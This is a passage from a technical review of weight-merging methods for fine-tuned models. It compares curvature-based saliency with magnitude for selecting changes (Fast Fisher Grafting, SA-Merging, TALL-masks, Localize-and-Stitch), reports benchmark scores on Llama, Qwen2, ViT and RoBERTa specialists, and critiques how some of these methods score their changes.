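In the Qwen2 test, Wang and colleagues used merging to recover lost skills. Further pretraining had improved the model's Japanese but weakened its Chinese and English, so they merged the later checkpoints with the original model. Their method averaged 74.16 over the three languages, compared with 73.97 for the original model and 72.28 for the best checkpoint. It kept the gain in Japanese, but Chinese recovered only to 80.46, below the original model's 83.51.

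Mahdavinia and colleagues introduced Fast Fisher Grafting, which takes its curvature from the running average of squared gradients that Adam already stores. Each weight's score is $v_i d_i^2$, where $v_i$ is that average and $d_i$ is the weight's change from its pretrained value. The method keeps the highest-scoring changes and returns the other weights to their pretrained values. Mahdavinia and colleagues credit both Optimal Brain Surgeon and Optimal Brain Damage, but the score is Optimal Brain Damage's because it uses only diagonal curvature.

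In the clearest comparison of saliency with size, researchers applied both scores to single specialists, without merging them, and measured how much skill each model kept. With 40% of the changes left, neither method hurt the models. With only 1% to 5% left, saliency was 10 to 16 points ahead on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. A programming specialist scored higher on HumanEval with 20% of its changes (83.4%) than with all of them (78.8%).

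The two scores also distributed the kept changes differently across the network. When 40% of the mathematics specialist's changes were kept overall, selection by saliency undid 99% of the changes to the first layer's query weights, which help determine where attention is directed, but only 18% of the changes to the fifth layer's value weights, which carry the information that attention passes on. Selection by size was much more even, undoing between 45% and 72% of the changes in each matrix.

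Mahdavinia and colleagues merged the five Llama 3.1 specialists by combining this selection with a curvature-weighted average, using $\sqrt{v_i}$ as the weighting. The scores below are averages over five skills.

| Changes kept | Plain averaging | Curvature-weighted averaging |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| High saliency only | 56.0 | 58.2 |

Curvature weighting lowered the score when the models kept all their changes and raised it only after selection. Mahdavinia and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from removing unimportant changes. The table fits that view, but selection alone added 0.9 points and did no better than TIES, at 56.5. They did not combine selection by size with the weighted average, so the result does not show that saliency makes a better mask for merging than size does. A single model trained on all the skills together scored 60.5.

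Adam's running averages take as much space as the model itself, so Mahdavinia and colleagues also tried storing only the sum of each row and column. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then needs 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The merged model's score fell only from 58.2 to 57.1.

### Masks that locate a skill

The word "grafting" comes from earlier work on finding where a fine-tuned model stores a skill. The aim is a small mask that preserves the skill when one transfers only the selected changes to the pretrained model:

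$$\min_{m}\; L_t(\theta_{\text{pre}} + m \odot \tau_t) \quad \text{with few ones in } m$$

Skill grafting trains the mask by gradient descent, and Fast Fisher Grafting replaces that search with a score. Localize-and-Stitch, by He and others, finds a small region of weights for each task and adds all the regions to the pretrained model. Like research on the lottery ticket hypothesis, these methods look for a small set of weights that is enough for a task. But the changes to those weights have already been trained and the rest of the network stays in place, so success does not show that the selected weights could have learned the skill alone. Lottery Ticket Adaptation is closer to the hypothesis because it resets the selected weights and retrains them.

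TALL-masks, by Wang, Dimitriadis and others, chooses weights for each task by comparing that task's change to each weight with the sum of all the tasks' changes. If a task changed a weight by 0.3 and the sum is 0.4, the difference is only 0.1, so the combined change still works for the task and the mask keeps the weight. If the sum is −0.2, the difference is 0.5 and the mask leaves the weight out. For merging, the method then discards weights that matter to only a few tasks. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it scored 43.23 on the Llama-2 specialists, almost the same as TIES, and 72.59 on Qwen2, between TIES and DARE.

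### Removing changes in rounds

Park and colleagues' SA-Merging needs no data or stored gradients. It builds on SynFlow, which adds up the strengths of all the paths through a network. If $R_t$ is that total for task $t$'s model, the score for each change is

$$s_t = \frac{\partial R_t}{\partial \tau_t} \odot \sum_j \tau_j$$

The first factor measures how strongly the weight's paths connect input to output, and the second is the combined change from all the models. The method removes the lowest-scoring 20% of each model's remaining changes, recomputes the scores and repeats. After ten rounds, about 11% of the changes remain ($0.8^{10}$), and the method adds these to the pretrained weights.

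SA-Merging follows the same schedule as iterative magnitude pruning, but unlike the search for lottery tickets, it doesn't train or rewind anything between rounds. Although its score is called "saliency", it is a first derivative, so it contains no estimate of the loss or its curvature.

Park and colleagues intend the second factor to favor changes on which the models agree, but taken literally, the score favors changes that make weights larger in absolute value. SynFlow uses absolute values, so the first factor has the same sign as the weight. Suppose a weight is 1 and every model lowers it by 0.1. The first factor is positive and the combined change is negative, so the score is negative and the method discards the change even though every model agrees on it.

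SA-Merging nevertheless performed much better than TIES. On the eight image tasks, it reached 85.9% with ViT-B/32 and 93.4% with ViT-L/14, compared with 72.4% and 86.0% for TIES. On eight language tasks with RoBERTa-Base, it kept 87.1% of the specialists' performance, compared with 64.7% for TIES. It also works with LoRA, where it removes whole patterns instead of single entries so that the added matrices stay thin. The gain was smaller there, with eight merged Flan-T5 specialists averaging 82.5, compared with 77.5 for TIES.

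These comparisons change the score, the rounds and the way of combining models at once, so they do not show how much the score contributes. WUDI-Merging, another method that needs no data, came close in the same tests, with 85.2% and 92.6% on the image tasks and 85.3% on RoBERTa-Base.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Merging Smarter, Generalizing Better*, use the word "saliency" for yet another measure, which is connected to Optimal Brain Damage only by name. Their score for a layer is the average distance between one model's changes and the mean of all the models' changes. They treat changes on which the models agree as redundant, and return a layer to its pretrained weights if its score is low for every model. This is nearly the reverse of what Park and colleagues intend, but Zhang and colleagues have a different goal, which is for the merged model to keep its ability on tasks outside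 the fine-tuning data.
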